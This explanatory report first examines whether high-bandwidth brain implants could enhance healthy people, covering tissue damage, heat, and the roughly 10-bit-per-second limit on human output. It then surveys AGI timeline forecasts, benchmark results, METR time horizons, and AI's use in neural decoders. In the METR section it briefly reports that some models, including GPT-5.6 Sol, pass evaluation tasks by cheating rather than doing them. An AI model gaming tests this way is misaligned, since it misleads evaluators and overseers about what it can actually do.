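The Utah array has a butcher number of 200, meaning it destroys 200 neurons for each one it records. At that ratio, recording 1,000 neurons would destroy only 200,000 of the brain's 86 billion, but recording 300 million would destroy 60 billion, which is most of the brain. At the Neuropixels ratio of 2.5, recording 300 million would destroy 750 million. That is less than 1% of the brain's neurons, but nearly 5% of the cortex's 16 billion or so if all the damage were there. Engineers might lower the ratio by making thinner probes. Norman argues that recording the whole brain would require a butcher number of zero,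 and he does not think electrodes can achieve that while still detecting single neurons.

Electronics also heat the tissue around them, and the brain tolerates a rise of only a degree or two. If each channel used five millionths of a watt, a thousand channels would use five thousandths of a watt, which is easy to manage. Three hundred million would use 1,500 watts, while the brain itself runs on about 20. Engineers would have to cut the power per channel 500-fold to bring the total down to 3 watts. The LessWrong advocate expected a device on this scale to need an outside power supply and probably a pump to circulate coolant between the skull and a radiator.

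The data then have to get out through the skull. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that a typical neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits a second. At that rate, 300 million neurons would produce 3 gigabits a second, more than a thousand times what a low-power Bluetooth link can carry. Sending the unprocessed voltages would take far more bandwidth, so the implant would have to pick out the useful signals first, which uses more power. An optical fibre could easily carry 3 gigabits a second, but it would need a permanent opening in the skin, which raises the risk of infection. The advocate doubted that the FDA would approve a device with cables and pipes coming out of the head.

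Damage, heat and data are not much of an obstacle to an implant with a few thousand channels, and become serious problems only at the scale the advocate has in mind for enhancement.

### Would more bandwidth help anyone think?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a higher-bandwidth link between brain and computer would not make people much smarter. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and the brain uses a large part of the cortex to make sense of them. Extra data would not speed up thought unless the parts of the brain that interpret data also improved. Those parts make up almost the whole brain, so improving them would amount to replacing the brain, and anyone who could build the replacement would already have AGI.

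Bostrom argued that even if the brain could learn to use a new stream of data, as a baby learns to see, a screen could present the same data to the eye without surgery. He also doubted that people could download knowledge directly, because each brain stores ideas in its own way. A device would have to translate between brains, which language already does.

A forum commenter supports Shulman's view that thinking speed is the bottleneck with an example about typing. Someone typing 100 words a minute could type a 40,000-word novel in under seven hours, but novels take far longer than that to write, so typing speed is not what limits novelists. The commenter allowed that some tasks do depend on the speed of input and output, and thought early interfaces would help with those.

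Zheng and Meister tried to measure the limit by asking how many different actions a person could choose between in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard someone hits a key. They expressed the answer in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question. In the game Twenty Questions, 20 well-chosen questions can identify one item among about a million. A player who takes a few seconds to think of the item has produced 20 bits in that time, or at most about 10 bits a second.

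Typing gives a more careful estimate:

1. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second.
2. At 5 characters a word, that is 10 characters a second.
3. Each character of English carries only about 1 bit, because the earlier text makes it easy to guess. After "Thank yo", the next letter is hardly in doubt.
4. The typist therefore transmits 10 × 1 = 10 bits a second.

Typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters, so slow fingers don't seem to be the explanation. Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks where people take in information without acting on it at once. A blindfold Rubik's cube champion studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits a second.

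| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising random binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfold | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

These rates span a factor of ten, so "10 bits a second" is only a rough figure. Some of the spread comes from how researchers count. Studies of 17 languages put speech at 39 bits a second, but *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) measured English conversation at 13, because it accounted for how well earlier words predict later ones. Other methods give even lower figures. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how uncertain a choice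 was and how long people saw the information they needed. From the point where accuracy fell, they estimated that people can process 3 to 4 bits a second when they have to select what matters.

These rates are tiny compared with the roughly one billion bits a second that the senses collect. Zheng and Meister conclude that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second however many electrodes were implanted, so he could use a telephone instead. They call the feeling of having much more to express the "Musk illusion". People could do any one of about a thousand things in the next second, so they feel as though they could do them all at once.

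### How close interfaces already are to the limit

Researchers can compare implanted interfaces by counting each character as one bit. The man in Card and colleagues' study, who speaks through his implant at 56 words a minute, transmits about 4.7 bits a second. Neuralink's fastest typists, at 40 words a minute, transmit about 3.3. The best implants need to become only two to four times faster to match ordinary typing or speech. Reaching that speed would transform a paralysed person's life, but a healthy person would gain almost nothing because they can already type and speak.

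Neuralink says its users have exceeded 10 bits a second, but it measured this by having them move a cursor to targets on a grid, where every target is equally likely. A typist scored the same way, with 30 equally likely keys, would get about 5 bits per keystroke and almost 50 bits a second, so Neuralink's figure doesn't show that its users have already reached the limit. Results for the same device also vary between tests. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second for a mouse, while Neuralink reports 8 to 10. The non-invasive Brainfingers device reached only 0.3 to 0.5.

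A better brain signal also doesn't automatically let the user say more. *World's fastest brain-computer interface* describes an EEG system that extracted 701 bits a minute when researchers used it to predict patterns from brain activity, but only 183 when people used it to communicate. Users chose one of 32 targets every 1.5 seconds, and each choice was worth 5 bits, so they couldn't exceed 200 bits a minute however good the signal was. Designers can raise that limit by adding targets or shortening the time for each choice.

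*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) argues that a similar gap would remain in a much better device. A wide interface might detect a word that the user considered and rejected, or an emotion they would rather keep private. Someone still has to decide which of these signals the user meant to express. Predictive software can reduce the number of choices the user makes, which would save time at first. But the more the device detects, the more its speed depends on how quickly the user can confirm what they want to express.

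### Objections to the 10-bit limit

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises a published objection by the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski. They accept that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought, but argue that it does not seem to apply to the unconscious control of movement, which they say engages most of the neurons in the nervous system. Sauerbrei told Zimmer (2024) that including the signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". This is a good reason to build high-bandwidth interfaces for artificial limbs, but a much weaker reason to build them for enhancement, since Sauerbrei called the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

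An interface may need many electrodes even if its output rate is low. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle compares an interface to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture of a car to read the few characters on its number plate. Angle works for Paradromics, which promotes high-data-rate implants, but Jiang agrees that reliably recovering a few bits a second may require far wider recording. More channels can therefore keep improving accuracy even if they don't raise the speed of thought.

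Angle also thinks that counting decisions leaves out most of what people value. He imagines a game in which a player throws a ball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each choice conveys one bit. A paralysed player could play by saying "left" or "right" to a robot, but would miss the throwing and the fun. Likewise, nobody who can see would swap vision for a spoken description. This is a strong case for wide interfaces that restore movement and the senses, and perhaps for selling new experiences to healthy people. But an immersive game would not meet the enhancement endpoint unless it also helped people think or work.

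The least settled objection is that people may think faster than they can act. Every figure in the table comes from something a person did with their body, or remembered and later reported, and Jiang points out that such measurements cannot rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings that never reaches the hands or mouth. The table gives some reason to expect a little room for improvement, since people read about three to four times as fast as they type. If they can form ideas as quickly as they follow someone else's, a perfect interface might triple their output. It would be hard to get from there to the thousandfold increase needed to match a computer.

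Jiang doubts that evolution would have produced a much faster hidden stream of thought. Mammals' brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, yet their rhythms run at similar frequencies, perhaps because they all control muscles that work at similar speeds. A brain that evolved to run a body may not have a much faster mode that a better interface could use. This evidence is only suggestive, and a direct test would require an interface that could read thoughts before they became actions.

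Similar doubts apply to loading skills into the brain. Jiang gives the example of copying a pianist's brain activity into someone else's brain. The pattern would have to fit the second person's hands, muscles, senses and habits of correcting mistakes, which develop together through practice. Stimulation might make practice more efficient without replacing it. Jiang leaves open whether an interface could write facts or abstract ideas.

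### What a few channels might do

A device needs very little bandwidth to change how well the brain works. Doctors already treat Parkinson's disease with a handful of electrodes. Zheng and Meister, making a different point, describe kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and parts of their visual cortex rewired. Learning that narrower range takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. If so little information can reorganise the cortex, a stimulator that sharpened attention, lifted mood or deepened sleep might not need any of the 18 doublings.

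Some of the best evidence concerns memory. Nautilus reports that researchers at Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center, the University of Southern California and other institutions stimulated the hippocampus, a region needed to form new memories, in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. The patients' short- and long-term memory improved by an average of 36%. If that is relative to each patient's own earlier score, someone who would have got 50 answers right out of 100 would get 68.

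Other trials have found smaller gains or none. *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory* (Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues, 2018) tested 25 epilepsy patients as they learned lists of words. Software monitored each patient's brain activity and stimulated the side of the temporal lobe only when it predicted that the patient would forget a word. Recall improved by about 15% compared with lists learned without stimulation. But *Direct Electrical Stimulation of the Human Entorhinal Region and Hippocampus Impairs Memory* (Jacobs, Miller and colleagues, 2016) stimulated the hippocampus and a neighbouring region at a fixed rhythm while 49 patients learned, and their memory got worse.

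These results suggest that both the place and the timing of stimulation matter, and that a device may have to record brain activity to time its stimulation. They are weaker evidence about healthy people, because epilepsy often damages memory and some of the gain may come from restoring a function that a healthy person still has. It is also unclear how much better scores on tests with pictures or word lists would translate into learning a language or doing a job.

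Non-invasive interfaces have had mixed results. According to Nautilus, a 2019 review by Valeriani, Cinel and Poli found that they had helped people tell shapes apart, follow several moving objects and spot a possible threat in a video. Stimulation had also temporarily improved spatial and working memory. Attempts to improve decisions were less successful because the recordings were too noisy unless researchers averaged them over repeated measurements or several people. The reviewers predicted that most kinds of non-invasive augmentation would be in field tests, or perhaps already in wearable products, by 2040.

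A device with only a few channels could plausibly reach the enhancement endpoint long before anyone builds a link with 300 million connections. Showing this would take a trial that compares the device with a sham version and lasts until the novelty wears off. The device would also have to beat cheap alternatives, so a memory implant must be more useful than notes on a phone, and an alertness headband must work better than coffee. The headband may have the easier task, because a screen or keyboard cannot keep someone awake.

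This kind of enhancement would not satisfy Musk or the LessWrong advocate. A person with a 15% better memory would still think at roughly human speed, and a stimulator that improved sleep would not bring its user any closer to merging with an AI.

### Linking brains to each other

The most ambitious reply to Bostrom and to Zheng and Meister is that an interface doesn't have to pass finished messages. The two halves of a brain exchange signals continuously, long before a decision forms, and the result is normally one mind. A link that joined two people's brains, or a brain and a computer, in the same way might avoid the 10-bit limit, because that limit applies to the brain's final output.

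Existing brain-to-brain links carry very little information. In BrainNet, a 2019 experiment at the University of Washington, two people looked at a falling block in a game like Tetris and decided whether it should rotate. EEG picked up each decision, and a magnetic pulse delivered it to a third person, who saw a flash for "yes" and nothing for "no". The third person could not see where the block had to fit but made the right choice about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment shows that one brain can send another a usable signal without surgery, but each message was a single bit, and speaking would have been faster.

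A link that shared thinking rather than decisions would therefore answer the bandwidth objection better than other forms of enhancement, but it would also have the greatest need for hundreds of millions of connections. Angle suggests that it may be possible to manage with less. The brain compresses information heavily between the senses and a decision, so there may be areas where a device could convey something rich with much less data. Nobody has shown where those areas are or whether they would work for abstract thought.

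The brain would also have to learn to use the link. Its two halves develop together from before birth, whereas an adult would be connecting to something unfamiliar. People with cochlear implants learn to understand speech through a small number of channels, so adult brains can adapt to some new signals. No one knows whether they could adapt to a computer that supplied half-formed ideas, and today's implants have too few connections to test it.

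## How near is strong AI, and why do forecasts differ?

AI systems score near the maximum on several of the hardest tests that a computer can grade, but OpenAI's agents still fail more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Forecasters who expect the test results to carry over to ordinary work predict strong AI within a year or two. Large panels of experts still predict it around 2050, partly because they are forecasting a more demanding milestone.

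### From almost nothing to almost full marks

In ARC-AGI-3, a system has to play small games without being told the rules or the goal. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on the same day in September, Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model keeps available. Only the lower score is comparable with other companies' results.

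FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version. It also reported that Epoch AI, which runs the test, had declared the test saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between the strongest systems.

AI may also be starting to solve open problems in mathematics. In late November, the blogger thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in the field. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has reportedly cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This is a second-hand account of a huge claim, but if it holds up, AI has helped solve a problem that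 mathematicians had been unable to solve for over 160 years.

But most work doesn't come with a program that can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review story, links the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a system practises on problems and a program rewards it for success. This training is much harder to arrange when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

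### Why METR's time horizons have become hard to read

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, by a human expert's time, at which it should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take.
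2. An AI agent attempts each task, usually six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.
4. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

An agent with a two-hour horizon may still fail at some jobs that take two hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

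Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and more recently about every four months. At the start of 2026, the best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* concludes that the writer's earlier median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 was too low, because Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

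In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR has too few tasks of that length. When it released the current set of tasks in January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated the others.

Cheating makes the problem worse, because some models now pass tasks without doing them. In June, METR (2026) calculated a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. The interval around the 71-hour figure ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

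Two outside analyses help show how far METR's time horizon trend can be trusted. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The trend is real, but a doubling at one point on it may represent much more progress than a doubling at another.

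In METR's capability update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warn that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update adds longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models did badly where they had to use judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

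### What the laboratories report about their own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks by themselves. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring a training run to 35% for launching one and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

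When asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, OpenAI's researchers gave a median answer of 30% of their team's computing power. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so that figure needs more caution than OpenAI's.

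The most influential figure comes from four outside researchers at METR, who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing staff. They used an index that combines a model's results on many tests, most of which have clear goals and checkable answers. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that the index rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and has risen by about 29 a year since. METR's central estimate is that progress is now 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests are, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

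METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. The speed-up adds 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, so if the guess is right, progress at Anthropic is roughly 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that METR, unlike a bank examiner, depends on Anthropic's cooperation for its access. The result also depends heavily on unreleased models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that one could argue, from public models alone, that the pace had hardly changed apart from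 a jump at Mythos.

### The forecasts and the events they are about

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has moved its forecasts furthest. In August 2026, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates than before for an "automated coder", meaning AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather have its automated researchers and no human ones than the best human researchers and no AI.

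METR's assessment changed the minds of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all forecast that this automated researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A company that no longer needs human researchers presumably doesn't need human programmers either, so the automated coder should exist by then too. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

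Their simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028, while their main model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. Three months earlier, even the fastest version of that model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. The forecast moved this far because of one heavily redacted study, so it could easily move again.

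Other people who follow the field closely are less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, expects very rapid progress within months. Mother Jones describes the most extreme of these warnings as outliers even among people who worry about AI takeover, and notes how small that group is. Many of the November forecasts also rely on the same METR study, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

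In July 2026, before METR's assessment came out, the much larger crowd on Metaculus forecast "weakly general AI" for August 2028 and the "first general AI system" for October 2032. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's working assumption that powerful AI by 2030 is "plausible". This is a weaker claim than a median forecast of 2030, since an event can be plausible at 20%.

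The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in April and May 2026 when AGI would arrive. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median estimate of that chance was 80%.

People who quote 2050 usually omit the condition that AGI arrives this century. If there is an 80% chance that it does, and a 50% chance that it then arrives by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), so the unconditional median must be later than 2050. If the conditional chance reached 75% in 2070, for example, the unconditional median would be around 2060. This calculation is approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are separate medians of many people's answers, and the same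 person need not have given both.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour. These figures come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted. A survey one year earlier gave 2060 and 2164. The 2023 respondents had seen none of the results described above.

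| Forecaster | Event | Date | Does physical work count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | No |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No |
| thezvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 | No |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | No |
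| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | AI at the level of the top 1% of skilled adults | Plausible by 2030 | No |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | Yes, a model car |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI across non-physical occupations | 2047, if before 2100 | No |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 | No |
| AI Impacts' survey, 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 | Yes |
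| AI Impacts' survey, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 | Yes |

### What separates the early dates from the late ones

Much of the disagreement is about whether success on tests carries over to messy work. METR thinks its tasks are much cleaner than most jobs. The tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas a professional depends on months of context and has to satisfy other people. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the whole result instead of a program checking parts of it.

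In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, who also expected brain interfaces to spread slowly, makes the strongest case that the gap between benchmarks and real work is large. He compares benchmark forecasts with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that agents there handle far shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest and that the gap is growing. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than METR's trend implies.

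Naam seems to be right about the level. OpenAI's agents succeed 46% of the time on tasks of two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on real research is probably two or three hours, against 11 hours or more on METR's tests. The growth rate is less clear. In October the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they did in March on tasks half as long, so the length they can manage at a given success rate has more than doubled in seven months. In OpenAI's October figures, success falls by about 11 points when the task length doubles. If the same were true of longer tasks, the length the agents can manage would have roughly quadrupled since March, which is close to METR's pace. Naam's 80% standard is fair for work that nobody will check, and the agents are improving most slowly by that standard.

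Forecasters also disagree about how much AI will speed up AI research. Better AI makes research faster, which produces better AI sooner, and the early forecasts depend heavily on this loop. A constant speed-up would not be enough to reconcile the early and late forecasts. Suppose an expert predicted AGI in 2050 by assuming the 2024 pace of progress, but progress runs 1.9 times as fast from now on. The remaining 23 years or so would shrink to about 12, which gives 2039. To predict 2027 instead, one has to think either that the speed-up will increase sharply or that AI is already much closer to AGI than the expert believed.

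Limited computing power, for instance, could slow the loop down, because even a million clever AI researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish. METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders have to take this on trust.

Forecasts can differ by decades depending on how strong AI is defined. A machine that does every task better than people should be able to do every job made up of those tasks, yet AI Impacts' respondents put the two events 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that many respondents were reacting to the wording, and the same review found that rephrasing one question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. The institute's experts also count only a system that customers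 can buy, so a superhuman researcher used only inside a laboratory in 2027 would not qualify.

The forecasts differ only partly because some include physical work. Metaculus' later date is for a definition that requires a robot to assemble a model car, which probably accounts for much of the four-year gap between its two dates. But the institute leaves out physical jobs, so slow progress in robotics can't explain why its experts say 2050.

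Forecasts differ even when people agree on the definition. Sarma and colleagues point out that people in the same organisation, with the same training and data, often reach very different conclusions.

### The sceptics' arguments

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that large language models, the technology behind Claude and GPT, will not lead to human-level intelligence. He still held this view in September 2026, according to the French outlet Alliancy. He argues that a system trained mainly to predict text doesn't acquire the understanding of the physical world that a child gets from watching and acting, and therefore can't plan reliably. ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against him, because it requires a system to discover how an unfamiliar world works. But its worlds are small and digital, and LeCun could reasonably ask to see a robot that can do household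 tasks.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks do well on problems like those in their training and fail unpredictably on others. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 partly fit this view, since much of its success depended on the software around it. But people also do better with a notebook, and an employer would not care which part of a system did the work.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, expected rising costs to bring "appreciable slowing in 2027+", as he wrote in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Laboratories have gained a lot recently from reinforcement learning and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. He argues that companies could increase spending on both very quickly because it started from a small base, but once it takes up a large share of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget. Nothing published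 so far rules out this argument, which will be tested soon. Unless AI researchers find cheaper methods, the speed-up that METR measured would have to continue despite rising costs.

Some sceptical predictions have already failed. In October 2025 one online sceptic put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%. Another writer predicted that AI would soon work through the mathematical literature and produce new results. The sceptic replied that models were only serving as search engines, but agreed that a model would have had a novel idea if it could read the literature and come up with new proofs. About a year later, thezvi was reporting a steady stream of AI proofs. The forecast still has six years to run, but one of the main reasons for it no longer holds.

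People much closer to the field have also been too cautious. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. These underestimates make 2050 look late, but they don't give a better date, because experts who misjudge benchmarks may still be right about how slowly test results turn into finished work.

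Optimists have made the same kind of mistake in the other direction. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to be better than radiologists within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. Reading scans was the part of a radiologist's job that a computer could most easily learn and be tested on.

### Is strong AI already here?

Some people think AGI has already been achieved. The economist Tyler Cowen said in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 was AGI, and after Astra's launch the Spanish newspaper Expansión ran an article headlined "AGI has arrived", though it also quoted Marcus disputing this. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which produces that test, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

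The foundation's caution makes sense even if one accepts the 99.9%. Learning an unfamiliar game quickly is a part of general intelligence that earlier systems lacked, so a low score was good evidence that a system was not AGI. A high score removes that objection but doesn't show that a system is AGI, because the games don't test whether it can run a project for six months, notice that a client has asked for the wrong thing, or decide which question is worth a year's work.

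Current AI falls short of AGI, if AGI means matching capable professionals at nearly all intellectual work. OpenAI's researchers still have to step in when AI attempts most of their half-day tasks, and METR's staff kept none of the tests it designed. People who believe AGI has arrived are usually thinking of how many subjects a chatbot can discuss, and they have a good case on tasks that last a few minutes.

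## Does progress in one field speed up or delay the other?

AI is already improving brain-computer interfaces, mainly by extracting more information from the same brain signals, while interfaces have so far contributed almost nothing to AI. This probably doesn't make interfaces more likely to come first, because AI speeds up software research more than surgery and clinical trials, and it removes some of the reasons a healthy person might want an interface. Most comparisons treat the two dates as independent.

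### What a language model adds to a decoder

In *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis* (2022), Metzger, Liu and colleagues measured how much of a decoder's accuracy comes from its language model. A man who could not speak spelled out sentences by silently trying to say code words, such as "alpha" for "a", while 128 electrodes on the surface of his brain recorded its activity. Every 2.5 seconds, a neural network estimated which letter he meant. The researchers later reprocessed the recordings with parts of the system switched off.

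The neural network alone got 35.1% of characters and nearly every word wrong, partly because it could not insert spaces. Limiting the output to a list of 1,152 words helped, but still allowed nonsense such as "Do no tooth at again" for "Do not do that again". The full system, which included a language model, got 6.13% of characters and 10.53% of words wrong. It did far worse when the researchers replaced the network's estimates with random letters, so the language model was not just generating likely sentences.

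Language models help non-invasive decoders too. In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, adding a language model cut the share of wrong words from 74.3% to 36.6% when the decoder combined five recordings of each word. With only one recording per word, the decoder still got 65.6% of words wrong with the language model.

A low word error rate can therefore come from reading the brain signal well or from a language model guessing well. Phoneme errors help separate the two, because researchers count them before the language model corrects anything. In *Decoding the decoder*, Olak, Boccato and Ferrante (2026) reprocessed Willett and colleagues' recordings and got 14.3% of phonemes wrong, compared with 19.7% originally. Newer AI does, then, read the signal itself better. But a rival decoder that relied much more heavily on language models got only 5.8% of words wrong,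 compared with 19.4% for theirs, despite making slightly more phoneme errors (15.3%). The review *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026) warns that such fluent output may go beyond what the brain signal supports.

Better software can also substitute for better hardware. Willett and colleagues found that doubling the number of electrodes cut word errors by about 43%. *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports a word error rate of 5.10% on a public benchmark built from the same recordings, compared with 9.76% for a standard decoder. That is a cut of about 48%, slightly more than the gain from one doubling of electrodes, which has taken about six years in human implants. The comparison is rough, because Willett and colleagues tested no more than 128 electrodes and the effect may weaken beyond that.

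### Learning from other people's recordings

Much of Zhang and colleagues' improvement came from training on many brains. They collected 367 hours of recordings from Utah arrays, about 98 hours from people and 269 from monkeys doing movement tasks. They trained a network to fill in hidden stretches of each recording, so nobody had to label what the person or monkey was trying to do. They then tuned the network on one person's attempted speech.

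Pretraining helped most where recordings were scarce. For imagined speech with a 50-word vocabulary, it reduced word errors by 39% to 45% compared with the same kind of network trained from scratch. That is encouraging for consumer devices, but human recordings helped more than monkey recordings, and few human recordings exist. The decoder also processes a whole sentence before producing any text, so it would have to be changed for live use and would lose some accuracy.

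Other results are less impressive. *CORTEG* (2026) describes a model trained on recordings from several patients that tracks finger movements using electrodes inside the skull. Across nine patients, its output correlated with the real movements at 0.554, compared with 0.542 for the best specialised decoder, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model adapted almost as well to a patient left out of the initial training, with a correlation of 0.551. Sharing recordings between patients may therefore shorten calibration more than it improves accuracy.

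Signals also drift, and training on more data has not solved that. When Olak and colleagues trained their decoder on 21 days of recordings and tested it on later days, its error rates were about 6 percentage points higher at first and 10 to 13 points higher as more time passed. A six-command system listed in *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) was about 91% accurate over three months without recalibration, but six commands are much easier to tell apart than a whole language.

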